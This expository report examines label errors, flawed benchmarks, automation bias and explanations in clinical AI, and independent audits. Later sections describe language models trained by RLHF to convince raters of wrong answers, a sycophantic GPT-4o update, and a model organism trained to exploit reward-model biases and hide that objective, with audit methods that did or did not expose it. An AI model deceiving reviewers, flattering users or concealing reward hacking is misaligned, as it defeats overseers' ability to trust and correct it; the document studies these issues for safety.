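A count of diagnoses is also an imperfect measure of illness, because doctors can only diagnose the patients they see. But Black patients in the sample had fewer outpatient visits (4.3 a year, compared with 4.9), so missed diagnoses would probably make the measured gap smaller than the true one.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect on the programme by simulating the replacement of healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

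They then trained three new models on the same kind of data, each with a different label. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table shows the share of each outcome that occurred among the 3% of held-out patients each model ranked highest.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
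|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the outcome it was trained to predict, so a developer comparing them on total costs would have picked the first. The models differ only modestly on the three outcomes, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first model to the third.

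Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* reports that Optum, the company behind the algorithm, called the study's conclusions "misleading" because health systems use much more than cost to select patients. At this hospital, however, the other information changed little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if patients had been picked at random among those with similar scores. Picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

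The manufacturer also repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it kept the training method and inputs the same but replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess to 7,758.

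### Errors in AI benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. A model reads the description of a fault and changes the code to fix it. Its solution counts as correct if it passes hidden tests, so the tests act as the labels. OpenAI created the set in 2024 from an older benchmark, after three experts had independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems so that faulty ones could be removed.

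Many faulty ones remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the 138 problems:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and demanded details that a correct solution does not need. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentions.
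- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description did not ask for. One problem described a single fault, but its tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that were difficult for o3, and amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. On one of them, it recalled a parameter from a later release of the software that the tests required but the description did not. OpenAI took this as a sign that the model had been trained on the answers. Matching a label that nobody could work out from the question therefore raises the model's score but is evidence of a fault in the test.

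OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. On its 731 public tasks, the pass rate of leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited these tasks too, using a pipeline that examined models' attempts and the records of their failures. The website NeuronFeed reports that the audit found serious faults in about 30% of the tasks. If so, only about 70% of the tasks are sound, and a model that passed 80.3% must have passed faulty tasks amounting to at least about 10% of the total.

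### Auditing only the failures

Starting an audit with the items that good models fail makes sense because wrong labels are concentrated there. But auditing only those items can only find right answers that were marked wrong. If a lenient test accepts a faulty program, or the answer key contains the same mistake as the model, the item counts as a success and nobody checks it.

Correcting only the failures also biases the score upwards. Suppose a model passes 400 of 500 problems, but 20 of those passes are wrong solutions that weak tests accepted. It fails the other 100, but 30 of those solutions are right. Its true accuracy is (400 − 20 + 30)/500 = 82%. An audit of the failures finds the 30 and raises the score from 80% to 86%, which is further from the truth. To find the 20 wrong solutions that passed, the auditors would have to check passes as well. A random sample of 100 passes would contain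 about five of them.

### Automated judges

Free-text answers rarely match a reference word for word, so researchers often use a program to mark which answers are correct. They then use these labels to test uncertainty estimates. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text. Sixty-one of them used such a program, and only 14 of those compared its labels with human judgments.

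To see how much wrong labels matter, Ilia and Aziz had people mark four small language models' answers to factual questions. They calculated the AUROC of seven uncertainty measures using the human marks, then again using the verdicts of automated judges. The judges ranged from programs that look for an exact match or overlapping words to language models such as GPT-5.4 mini.

Even random mistakes by a judge change the AUROC. Let *a* be the share of truly right answers among those the judge marks as right, and *b* the share of truly right answers among those it marks as wrong. If the judge's mistakes have nothing to do with the uncertainty measure, then

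measured AUROC = ½ + (*a* − *b*) × (true AUROC − ½)

If half of the answers are right and the judge mislabels 10% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, then *a* − *b* = 0.8. A true AUROC of 0.92 is then measured as 0.84, and one of 0.69 as 0.65. The AUROC drops more for better measures, but the ranking of the measures stays the same.

Real judges also changed the ranking of the measures. The next table shows a striking case, Qwen2.5 7B's answers to trivia questions. According to the human marks, the best of the seven measures was semantic confidence, which is the share of sampled answers that do not contradict the model's main answer. The worst was predictive entropy, which measures how widely the model's probability is spread over possible texts.

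| Source of the labels | AUROC of semantic confidence | AUROC of predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Human marks | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Judges that agreed well with the human marks | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Judges that agreed poorly | 0.71 | 0.96 |

A researcher who relied on the poor judges would have concluded that the worst measure was almost perfect. This can happen when the judge and the uncertainty measure make related mistakes. For example, a judge that requires an exact match rejects correct answers that contain extra words. A measure that assigns more uncertainty to longer answers will then look better than it is, because it predicts the judge's mistakes. Earlier work cited by Ilia and Aziz found that answer length biases both judges and uncertainty measures.

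Choosing an accurate judge helps but is not enough, because judges with similar accuracy ranked the uncertainty measures differently. Ilia and Aziz therefore recommend testing a judge in the evaluation where it will be used, by comparing the rankings from its verdicts with those from human marks. They had only 100 marked answers, all short, for each combination of model and question set, so their exact figures are uncertain, but this was enough to tell good judges from bad ones.

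### Labelling again, or measuring something else

The most obvious remedy is to have other people label the same cases without seeing the old labels or the model's answers, which might influence them. If two annotators are each wrong on a random 5% of yes-or-no cases, they disagree on 9.5% and are both wrong on only 0.25%. A third person can then settle the disagreements. But if both follow the instructions that treat scars as pneumonia, they agree on all those X-rays. New annotators therefore need different instructions or better evidence, such as a later scan. Repetition alone may not be enough, as shown by SWE-bench Verified, where each problem had three independent reviews.

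Careful annotators can also disagree because a question has no single right answer. Ilia and Aziz had two annotators mark the same answers for part of their data. The annotators' agreement was 0.88 for ordinary trivia questions and 0.75 for ambiguous ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Relabelling doesn't help if the label measures the wrong quantity. With the cost algorithm, new annotators would read the same amounts off the same bills. Blood tests exposed the algorithm's error because they gave a second measure of health that doesn't depend on spending in the way that bills do. If the researchers had instead counted the medicines that insurers paid for, patients who received less care would probably again have looked healthier than they were.

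### Tracing where values came from

Many scientific datasets come from published papers, which makes it possible to compare several reports of the same quantity. Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026), in *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, used a language model to collect measurements of how crystals respond to electric fields. One of their checks takes the logarithm *y* of each reported value and calculates

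*z* = 0.6745 × (*y* − median) / (median distance from the median)

with a lower limit on the denominator. It flags a value as suspicious if *z* is above 3.5 or below −3.5. If the value differs from the median by almost exactly a factor of 10 or 100, the program suggests that someone misplaced a decimal point and proposes a correction.

This works well for isolated mistakes. But suppose the true value is 3, two papers report 3 and 3.1, and a third reports 30 by mistake. Four later papers copy the 30. The median of the seven reports is then 30, so the check flags the two correct values and proposes multiplying the 3 by ten. The same seven numbers could have been reported if the true value were 30, so no formula could tell from them alone which value is correct. Manoj and colleagues conclude that statistics alone cannot distinguish the truth from a systematic error that most reports share.

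Tracing the sources can reveal the error. Once someone finds that four of the papers took their value from the third, only three independent measurements remain, and the 30 stands out. This requires recording where each value came from and whether the paper measured or quoted it. In one run, Manoj and colleagues extracted 816 values and held back or rejected 86 of them because they appeared to be quoted from other work.

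They add that a model trained on copied errors will give uncertainty estimates that are too low, because the copies look like independent agreement. They did not measure this effect, but one would expect it from any estimate based on the spread of the data.

### Physical and logical constraints

A value that breaks a law of physics or logic must be wrong, however many papers repeat it. Some checks need only one record: a refractive index cannot be below 1, and the symmetry of a crystal forces some of its coefficients to be zero. Others combine several values. For certain crystals,

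*e* = 2 × *d* × *c*

where *e* is the electric charge per unit area that a shearing strain produces, *d* describes the shear that an electric field produces, and *c* is the stiffness. For one crystal, the language model had extracted *e* = 5.16 and *c* = 25 (in coulombs per square metre and gigapascals). These imply that *d* is 103 picometres per volt, but the extracted value was 10.73. The factor of nearly ten pointed to a mistake in the units.

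Manoj and colleagues tested such equations on published measurements of two crystals by inserting ten realistic errors, one at a time. The equations exposed eight. They missed a 10% change, which was smaller than the measurement uncertainty, and a number taken from the wrong cell of a table, because using the wrong cell had little effect on the result.

They also compared all 112 values that their system had accepted from three papers with a reference set compiled by hand. Thirty of these accepted values were defective. Checks that did not use the reference set, mostly symmetry rules, flagged 21 of the 30, along with a few correct values. The three papers were old and full of tables, so the error rate in modern papers is probably lower.

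Test data need the same checks as training data. In a simulation where 15% of the values were wrong, cleaning the training data reduced a model's true error by 22%, but the reduction appeared to be only 16% when measured against uncleaned test values.

Constraints can't detect a wrong value that is physically possible. In seven of the nine defects that the checks missed in the three papers, a correct number was assigned to a wrong coefficient that the crystal's symmetry allows. The other two were unit errors in values that couldn't be tested against an equation because the system hadn't extracted usable stiffness data for them.

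## What do expert reviewers see, and what do they miss?

A program can flag a physically impossible value, but it may take a doctor to notice that a plausible diagnosis is wrong for a particular patient. Experts can judge a model's answers one at a time, examine the features or reasons behind them, or search for cases where the model fails.

When reviewers judge answers one at a time, those who see the answer first are much less likely to notice that it is wrong.

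### The pull of the model's answer

People who work with automated systems tend to accept the output even when other information contradicts it, which researchers call automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that this bias leads people to follow wrong advice and to overlook problems the system did not flag.

In an experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested how clinicians respond to a model's systematic errors. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. They assessed two patients without help and then six with a model's ratings. For three of those six patients, the ratings came from a reasonably accurate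 model, and for the other three they came from a model the researchers had deliberately trained to be biased. One biased model gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced the rating. For the biased pneumonia model, the heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

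| Ratings shown | Change in accuracy from the unaided 73% |
|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points |
| Accurate model with heatmaps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps should have exposed the bias, but they improved accuracy on the biased ratings by only about 2 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so a modest benefit is still possible. Each clinician also saw only three biased ratings, probably too few to notice a pattern such as ratings rising with age.

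Experience only partly protects reviewers from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so even they gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Correct suggestions may have raised the higher figure in each group, so the gap does not measure the harm from wrong suggestions alone.

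Training people to be critical of AI does not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output. They diagnosed six fictitious patients and could choose to consult suggestions from ChatGPT. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six suggestions. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free suggestions. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the two groups did equally well on the three patients without planted errors, the errors lowered scores on the other three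 by about 28 points.

### Reviewing without the model's answer

In blind labelling, reviewers judge each case without seeing the model's answer, and someone else compares their judgement with that answer. Hiding only the source of the answer would not be enough. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whatever the label.

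Blind labelling also removes the temptation to accept a suggested label to save work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested annotations and were less likely to correct a wrong one if the correction took extra effort. The same could easily happen in a review program where reviewers can approve with one click but have to write a paragraph to object.

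Blind reviewers make mistakes too, so it helps to have two experts judge each case independently (double reading) and a third settle their disagreements (adjudication). The third expert should not see the model's answer either. Otherwise that answer will influence the decision on the hardest cases, and the model's accuracy on them will look better than it is.

Reviewers may also pick up a model's bias from working with it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, a 2026 experiment in which 175 students classified fictitious tissue samples, treats this as a known effect that warnings can reduce. People who have never used the model are therefore safer for blind labelling.

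Doctors who use a model in their daily work can still write down their own judgement before they see its answer. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the first decision, the model's result and the final decision, then counting the errors that the model corrected and the right decisions it overturned. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) did this with 46 physicians who answered questions about skin disease. The physicians were right on 70.8% of the questions at first, and on 82.6% after they saw a language model's answer with its sources. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, which the final accuracy alone would not have shown.

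A model still seems to help doctors who form their own opinion first. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors used an AI system either before or after forming their own opinion. Both groups did better than doctors with conventional resources, but doctors working with the AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone. To improve on a model's accuracy, a doctor has to correct more errors than they introduce by rejecting the model's right answers.

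An expert's rejection of a model's suggestion is poor evidence that the model is wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of examinations for early esophageal cancer, examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. A hospital that counted every rejected suggestion as a model error would have counted these correct suggestions as errors.

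Another approach is to still show the answer but add a warning where it looks doubtful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians who consulted ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a coloured accuracy rating for each suggestion. Each rating was the average from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

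However, the researchers had planted these errors by hand, so the three rating models were not especially likely to make them too. Other models are more likely to share an error that ChatGPT makes by itself, and they would then rate it as accurate. The trial shows that physicians respond to a good warning, but the warnings may be worse for errors that were not planted.

### Why small tilts are invisible case by case

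Suppose a model measures tumours on scans, and its measurements are 1 millimetre too large on average. Because the tumours' edges are blurred, the difference between the model's measurement and an expert's also varies from tumour to tumour, with a standard deviation of about 3 millimetres. If the model gives 21 millimetres and the expert would have said 20, no sensible reviewer will object, and the reviewer will probably approve the next few measurements too.

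Pooling many cases can reveal a systematic error if the expert measures each tumour without seeing the model's figure. Over 100 tumours, the average difference between the expert's and the model's measurements has a standard error of 3/√100 = 0.3 millimetres. An average difference of 1 millimetre is then more than three standard errors from zero, which would rarely happen by chance. Pooling the approvals does not help, because 100 approvals out of 100 look like a perfect record.

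Yes-or-no decisions work similarly. Suppose a model and a panel of blind reviewers disagree about surgery for 100 of 1,000 borderline patients. Each of the model's 100 recommendations may be defensible. But if neither side tended to recommend surgery more often, the model should recommend it in about 50 of these cases, give or take 5. If it recommends surgery in 68, it differs systematically from the panel.

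Seeing the model's answer first would shrink such a difference. Let *g* be the model's measurement, *r* the one the reviewer would have made alone, and *w* the fraction of the distance that the reviewer moves towards the model. The reviewer reports *r* + *w*(*g* − *r*), so the remaining difference is

*g* − [*r* + *w*(*g* − *r*)] = (1 − *w*)(*g* − *r*)

If reviewers move three quarters of the way, a tilt of 1 millimetre looks like 0.25 millimetres, and someone may dismiss it as harmless.

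Pooling can show that the model and the reviewers differ, but not which is wrong. Finding out whether the tumours are really smaller requires a better measurement, such as one taken after surgery. The number of cases to review depends on the smallest difference that would matter, because detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many cases.

### Do explanations help people notice errors?

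Having a model explain its answers helps reviewers catch more errors only if the explanations look worse when the answers are wrong. Explanations that look equally good either way may just make reviewers trust the model more. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easier than solving the problem alone.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested several formats on people who could follow an argument but mostly could not solve the problem themselves. For each format, 25 high school graduates judged a language model's answers to eight difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Four answers were right and four were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The percentages of accepted answers below are calculated from the paper's accuracy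 figures.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning text | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Full reasoning text | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

One-sided arguments made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Arguments for and against led to the fewest accepted errors, and Palod and colleagues conclude that only this format helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their results don't fully support that conclusion, because people made just as many correct judgements when they saw the full reasoning text. With about 100 judgements of wrong answers per format, even the gap between 58% and 47% could be due to chance. Still, asking for the case against an answer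 takes little effort and is worth trying.

In the study by Chanda and colleagues, support from cited sources was a helpful sign that the model's answer was right, but it could also mislead. After answering alone, the physicians saw the model's answer and judged whether its cited sources supported it. For 192 questions, three physicians rated the sources. When a majority thought that at least one source supported the answer, the model was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. But a majority saw support for most answers, including about 11 of the model's 24 wrong ones.

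Those errors misled physicians more often. In 48 decisions, a physician was right at first and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no support for the model's answer in the sources, but in only 8 of the 23 where they saw support. Even with so few cases, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, the physicians judged the sources themselves, so some may have found a source convincing because they already wanted to change their minds.

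The most favourable study of explanations is *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), in which 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and scans. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without help, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors.

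Their other results do not support this explanation very well. The step-by-step diagnoses were right more often (80% of cases, compared with 75%). When the diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the advice about equally often with step-by-step reasoning (30.4%) and with the plain answer (30.6%). With a list of five possible diagnoses, they followed a wrong first suggestion 80% of the time. When the researchers kept only the cases where all formats were equally right or wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect, although this excluded some cases where advice mattered most. The reasoning may have helped radiologists accept right advice more than it helped them reject wrong advice.

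Reviewers' own ratings are not enough to establish whether an explanation was useful. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive-care doctors chose drug doses for patients with sepsis. An AI recommendation shifted their doses by about the same amount with or without an explanation, and doctors who rated the explanations as more useful did not follow the explained recommendations more closely.

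### Finding shortcuts by examining features

Explanations have worked better for researchers who examine a model at length than for clinicians deciding about one patient. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a large set of hospital records, using variables that nobody had selected beforehand. A closer look showed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of death. No test on records from the same hospital would have exposed this as a fault, because the visits did precede deaths. Anyone who knows hospitals can see that staff call a priest when they already expect a patient to die, and that the predictions would get worse if this habit changed.

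Abgrall and colleagues also describe a study by DeGrave and colleagues of models that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. The researchers used heatmaps and a program that altered an image until it looked like one from the other class. Both methods showed that some models relied on the patient's position or on the letter "R" that marks the right side of the image.

Sometimes an inspection finds the reason for a model's errors only after its accuracy drops. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Amann, Blasimme and colleagues, 2020) describes a model from Mount Sinai hospital in New York that identified high-risk patients from X-rays very well there but poorly elsewhere. It had learned to recognise the X-ray machine the hospital used for intensive-care patients.

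In all of these cases, a person could recognise the shortcut once it was pointed out. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations of a model's answers reveal a shortcut when the user does not know what to look for. They added artificial signals to training images, such as a small tag or a blurred background, so that the models verifiably relied on them. They tried three kinds of explanation: heatmaps, scores for how much a chosen concept affects the answer, and lists of the training examples that most influenced it. None reliably revealed an unknown signal, and the blur was especially hard to find. Some heatmaps also suggested a shortcut in models that did not have one.

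Blur is harder to identify with a heatmap than a tag is, because a tag has its own location while blur covers a whole region. A heatmap that highlights this region does not show whether the model used the objects in it or their sharpness. Abgrall and colleagues note that saliency maps (another name for such heatmaps) can indicate which part of an image a model relies on, but not which feature of that part. A concept score has a different weakness, because someone must first think of testing the concept "blur".

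Later methods try to list a model's features without requiring the user to name them first. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could succeed by detecting the person's sex. The researchers split the language model's internal activations into many features. A person looked at the texts in which each feature was active and marked the features unrelated to profession, and the researchers removed these from the calculation. The classifier then did much better on biographies in which sex and profession were unrelated, although its training data included no such examples.

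This is an advance on heatmaps, but it is not a full test with an unknown shortcut, because the researchers had created the shortcut themselves and features about sex are easy to recognise in a text. Auditors with access to a model's internals can use similar tools on shortcuts that someone else has hidden.

Explanations can also become less useful for finding errors when developers make them more agreeable to experts. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) explains an insulin-dosing model by fitting a simpler formula to its outputs, with penalties when the formula conflicts with medical knowledge. Three endocrinologists compared explanations produced with and without the penalties for 40 cases, in mixed order and without knowing which was which. They considered the explanations produced with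 the penalties more correct.

The blind comparison is good practice, but it measures whether an explanation agrees with medicine, not whether it agrees with the model. The penalties apply to the formula and leave the dosing model unchanged. If that model relied on something irrelevant, such as the patient's ward, a penalty could remove the ward from the explanation without removing it from the model. The doctors would then see a medically sound explanation for a dose that still depended on the ward.

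### Paying people to find confident errors

Experts can search for failures instead of reviewing whatever cases come up. Random review is inefficient when confident errors are rare. If a classifier is wrong on one in 1,000 of the web pages it confidently calls harmless, a reviewer has to read about 1,000 of those pages to find one error. A reviewer who can guess where the classifier is weak may find one much sooner.

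Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2015) turned this search into a game in *Beat the Machine*. They paid people to submit web pages that would be misclassified by models built to detect objectionable content, such as hate speech. The reward grew with the size of the model's error. If a model gave a page a 2% probability of containing hate speech and human judges decided that it did, the error was 0.98, and the player earned much more than for a hate speech page that the model had given 45%. To earn more, players therefore had to look for confident errors instead of borderline cases.

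Players found more errors than the usual testing methods did, and many more of the errors that the model made confidently. Attenberg and colleagues also report that the errors formed coherent areas that the model had missed completely, and were not just isolated oddities. A developer can collect training examples from such an area.

The share of submissions that fool the model does not measure its error rate, because people chose the pages for their difficulty. If the model gets 300 of 1,000 submissions wrong, its error rate in normal use could still be 0.1%. If a search finds no confident errors, the model may make few of them, or none of the players may have thought of the right topic.

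Red teaming is the current practice most like this game. Before releasing a model, developers ask people to attack it and report what they find. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI recruited more than 50 experts from fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk. These experts can recognise a subtly wrong answer about chemistry that an ordinary player would accept.

But much of a red team's work is finding requests that make a model give dangerous help, and such help may be accurate. A wrong but harmless answer about tax law might not count as a success. To find confident errors, a developer would have to reward experts for finding wrong answers and check that the model repeats them. For example, an expert might earn a bonus only if the model gives the same wrong answer in at least nine of ten attempts. A second expert should confirm that the answer is wrong without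 knowing who would get the bonus, because the first has a financial reason to call it wrong.

### Experts with the same misconception

Reviewers can detect an error only if they know better than the model. If a medical textbook contains a mistake, the reviewers may have learned it as students and the model from texts based on the book. The reviewers will then mark the model's answer as right, even with blind labelling, double reading and adjudication. They would also miss the mistake if they searched for errors, because they believe it is correct.

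Such misconceptions can become standard practice. For years, formulas for estimating kidney function included a patient's race, which Abgrall and colleagues cite as a practice that increased disparities in the diagnosis of kidney disease. A model trained on these estimates would have reproduced them, and a doctor who checked its results with the usual formula would have found nothing wrong. Reviewers from a different field or country may help, and so may a measurement that does not depend on the formula.

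Experts can also be wrong when they object. Some doctors in the study by Nagendran and colleagues commented that the features behind the AI's recommendations did not seem physiologically plausible. The AI might have been using a shortcut, or a real pattern that doctors had not noticed. Abgrall and colleagues mention a commercial index that predicts low blood pressure during surgery from the shape of the pulse wave, although nobody has a simple physiological explanation for the link. An implausible feature is a good reason to test the model, for example by changing the feature or trying the model on cases where the feature should not be related to the outcome.

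### Answers trained to win approval

The experts' task becomes harder when a model has learned from human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models, people rate answers and the model learns to produce answers that get high ratings. This method rewards answers that the raters believe are right, whether or not they are.

Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and raters approve 90% of the right ones regardless of style. They approve 30% of wrong answers written in a plain style, but 60% of those written in a polished style. Training for approval will favour the polished style. If the model's accuracy stays the same, the share of approved answers that are wrong rises from 25% (0.15/0.60) to 40% (0.30/0.75). The approval rate also rises, from 60% to 75%, so the model seems to have improved.

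*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found this effect with ordinary training that nobody had designed to deceive. People had 3 to 10 minutes to judge either an answer to a question about a long text or a program written to solve a problem. After training, the models were better at convincing these people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the texts and by 18 points for the programs. Wen and colleagues also tried probes of the models' internal activations, which can detect deliberate deception but did not detect this unintended kind.

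These reviewers worked under time limits, and would catch more faulty programs if they had a whole day and the means to run many tests. But reviewers of language models often have to judge many answers quickly, and wrong answers take longer to judge as they become more convincing. Palod and colleagues' experiment with newer models suggests that persuasive arguments can raise acceptance of wrong answers even when the model hasn't been trained on reviewers' approval, although the increase they found was within the range of chance.

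In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which probably weakened the signals that had kept flattery in check. Before the release, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company's tests had looked good and users in a small trial had liked the new version. OpenAI had no release test for flattery. It gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

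## How well do independent audits find hidden faults?

In an audit, people independent of a model's developers choose a question in advance, gather their own evidence and report the answer. The University of Michigan's test of the Epic Sepsis Model was an audit in this sense, because the researchers chose the question, the patients and the definition of sepsis themselves. By contrast, when expert testers told OpenAI that the updated GPT-4o felt slightly off, the company decided how much weight to give their impression.

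What auditors can find also depends on their level of access:

- Outputs only. Auditors send inputs and read the answers, as a customer would. They see a fault only if one of their inputs triggers it.
- Training data. Auditors can search the training examples for repeated mistakes, or for texts that teach a strange habit, without having to trigger anything.
- Internal activations. Auditors can look for features connected with a fault, or change the activations and see how the answers change.

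Some auditors may also train the model further and watch how it responds. They don't always need a copy of the model to do this, because some companies let customers fine-tune models through an online service.

Auditors who can see only a model's outputs are unlikely to find a rare fault unless they can guess what triggers it. If a fault appears in one of every 10,000 conversations, a random sample of 2,000 conversations has an 18% chance of including it.

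### Gender Shades

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, audited commercial programs that classify a face as male or female to see whether the error rate depended on sex and skin type together. Existing test sets were poorly suited for this because 79.6% of the people in one (IJB-A) and 86.2% in another (Adience) had lighter skin. If half of the darker-skinned people in Adience are women, a program that misclassified a third of these women would lose only about 2.3 points of overall accuracy.

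For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a new set of photographs, balanced by sex and skin type, and ran three companies' gender classification programs on it. They needed access only to the programs' outputs. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but were no higher than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) followed up on the first audit a year later. All three companies had released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for this group.

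The difference suggests that publicly naming companies made them fix the problem, though the first audit did not include Amazon's or Kairos's programs. The re-audit also used the same photographs, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other faces.

### Planting a known fault

Gender Shades found a serious fault, but its results cannot show how many others it missed, because nobody has a complete list of a commercial program's faults. The only direct way to measure an audit's sensitivity, the share of faults it finds, is to plant a fault and see whether auditors who don't know what it is can find it.

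In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training from human feedback. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues explained how the training worked and repeated it in a simpler form on an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025).

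First, the model learned from synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers that recommend films or encourage people to vote. Further training then rewarded the model for exploiting most of these biases and for hiding that it was doing so. The replicated model also exploited five biases that its creators had left out of this second stage, so it had learned something more general than the specific behaviors it was rewarded for.

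*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the original model found its hidden objective. Making the model write the user's next message instead of its own answer gave hints about its biases in 1.2% of samples. Having it complete a third-person text about "the assistant" gave hints in 11.4%. Even at 1.2%, 100 samples have a 70% chance of containing at least one hint, though someone still has to recognise it.

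Neither method worked on the replicated model after it had learned to conceal its objective. Its creators found an internal feature that was active whenever the model exploited a bias, whether by recommending a film or by adding needless decimal places. But they already knew the fault, and they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't know it.

### Automated auditors

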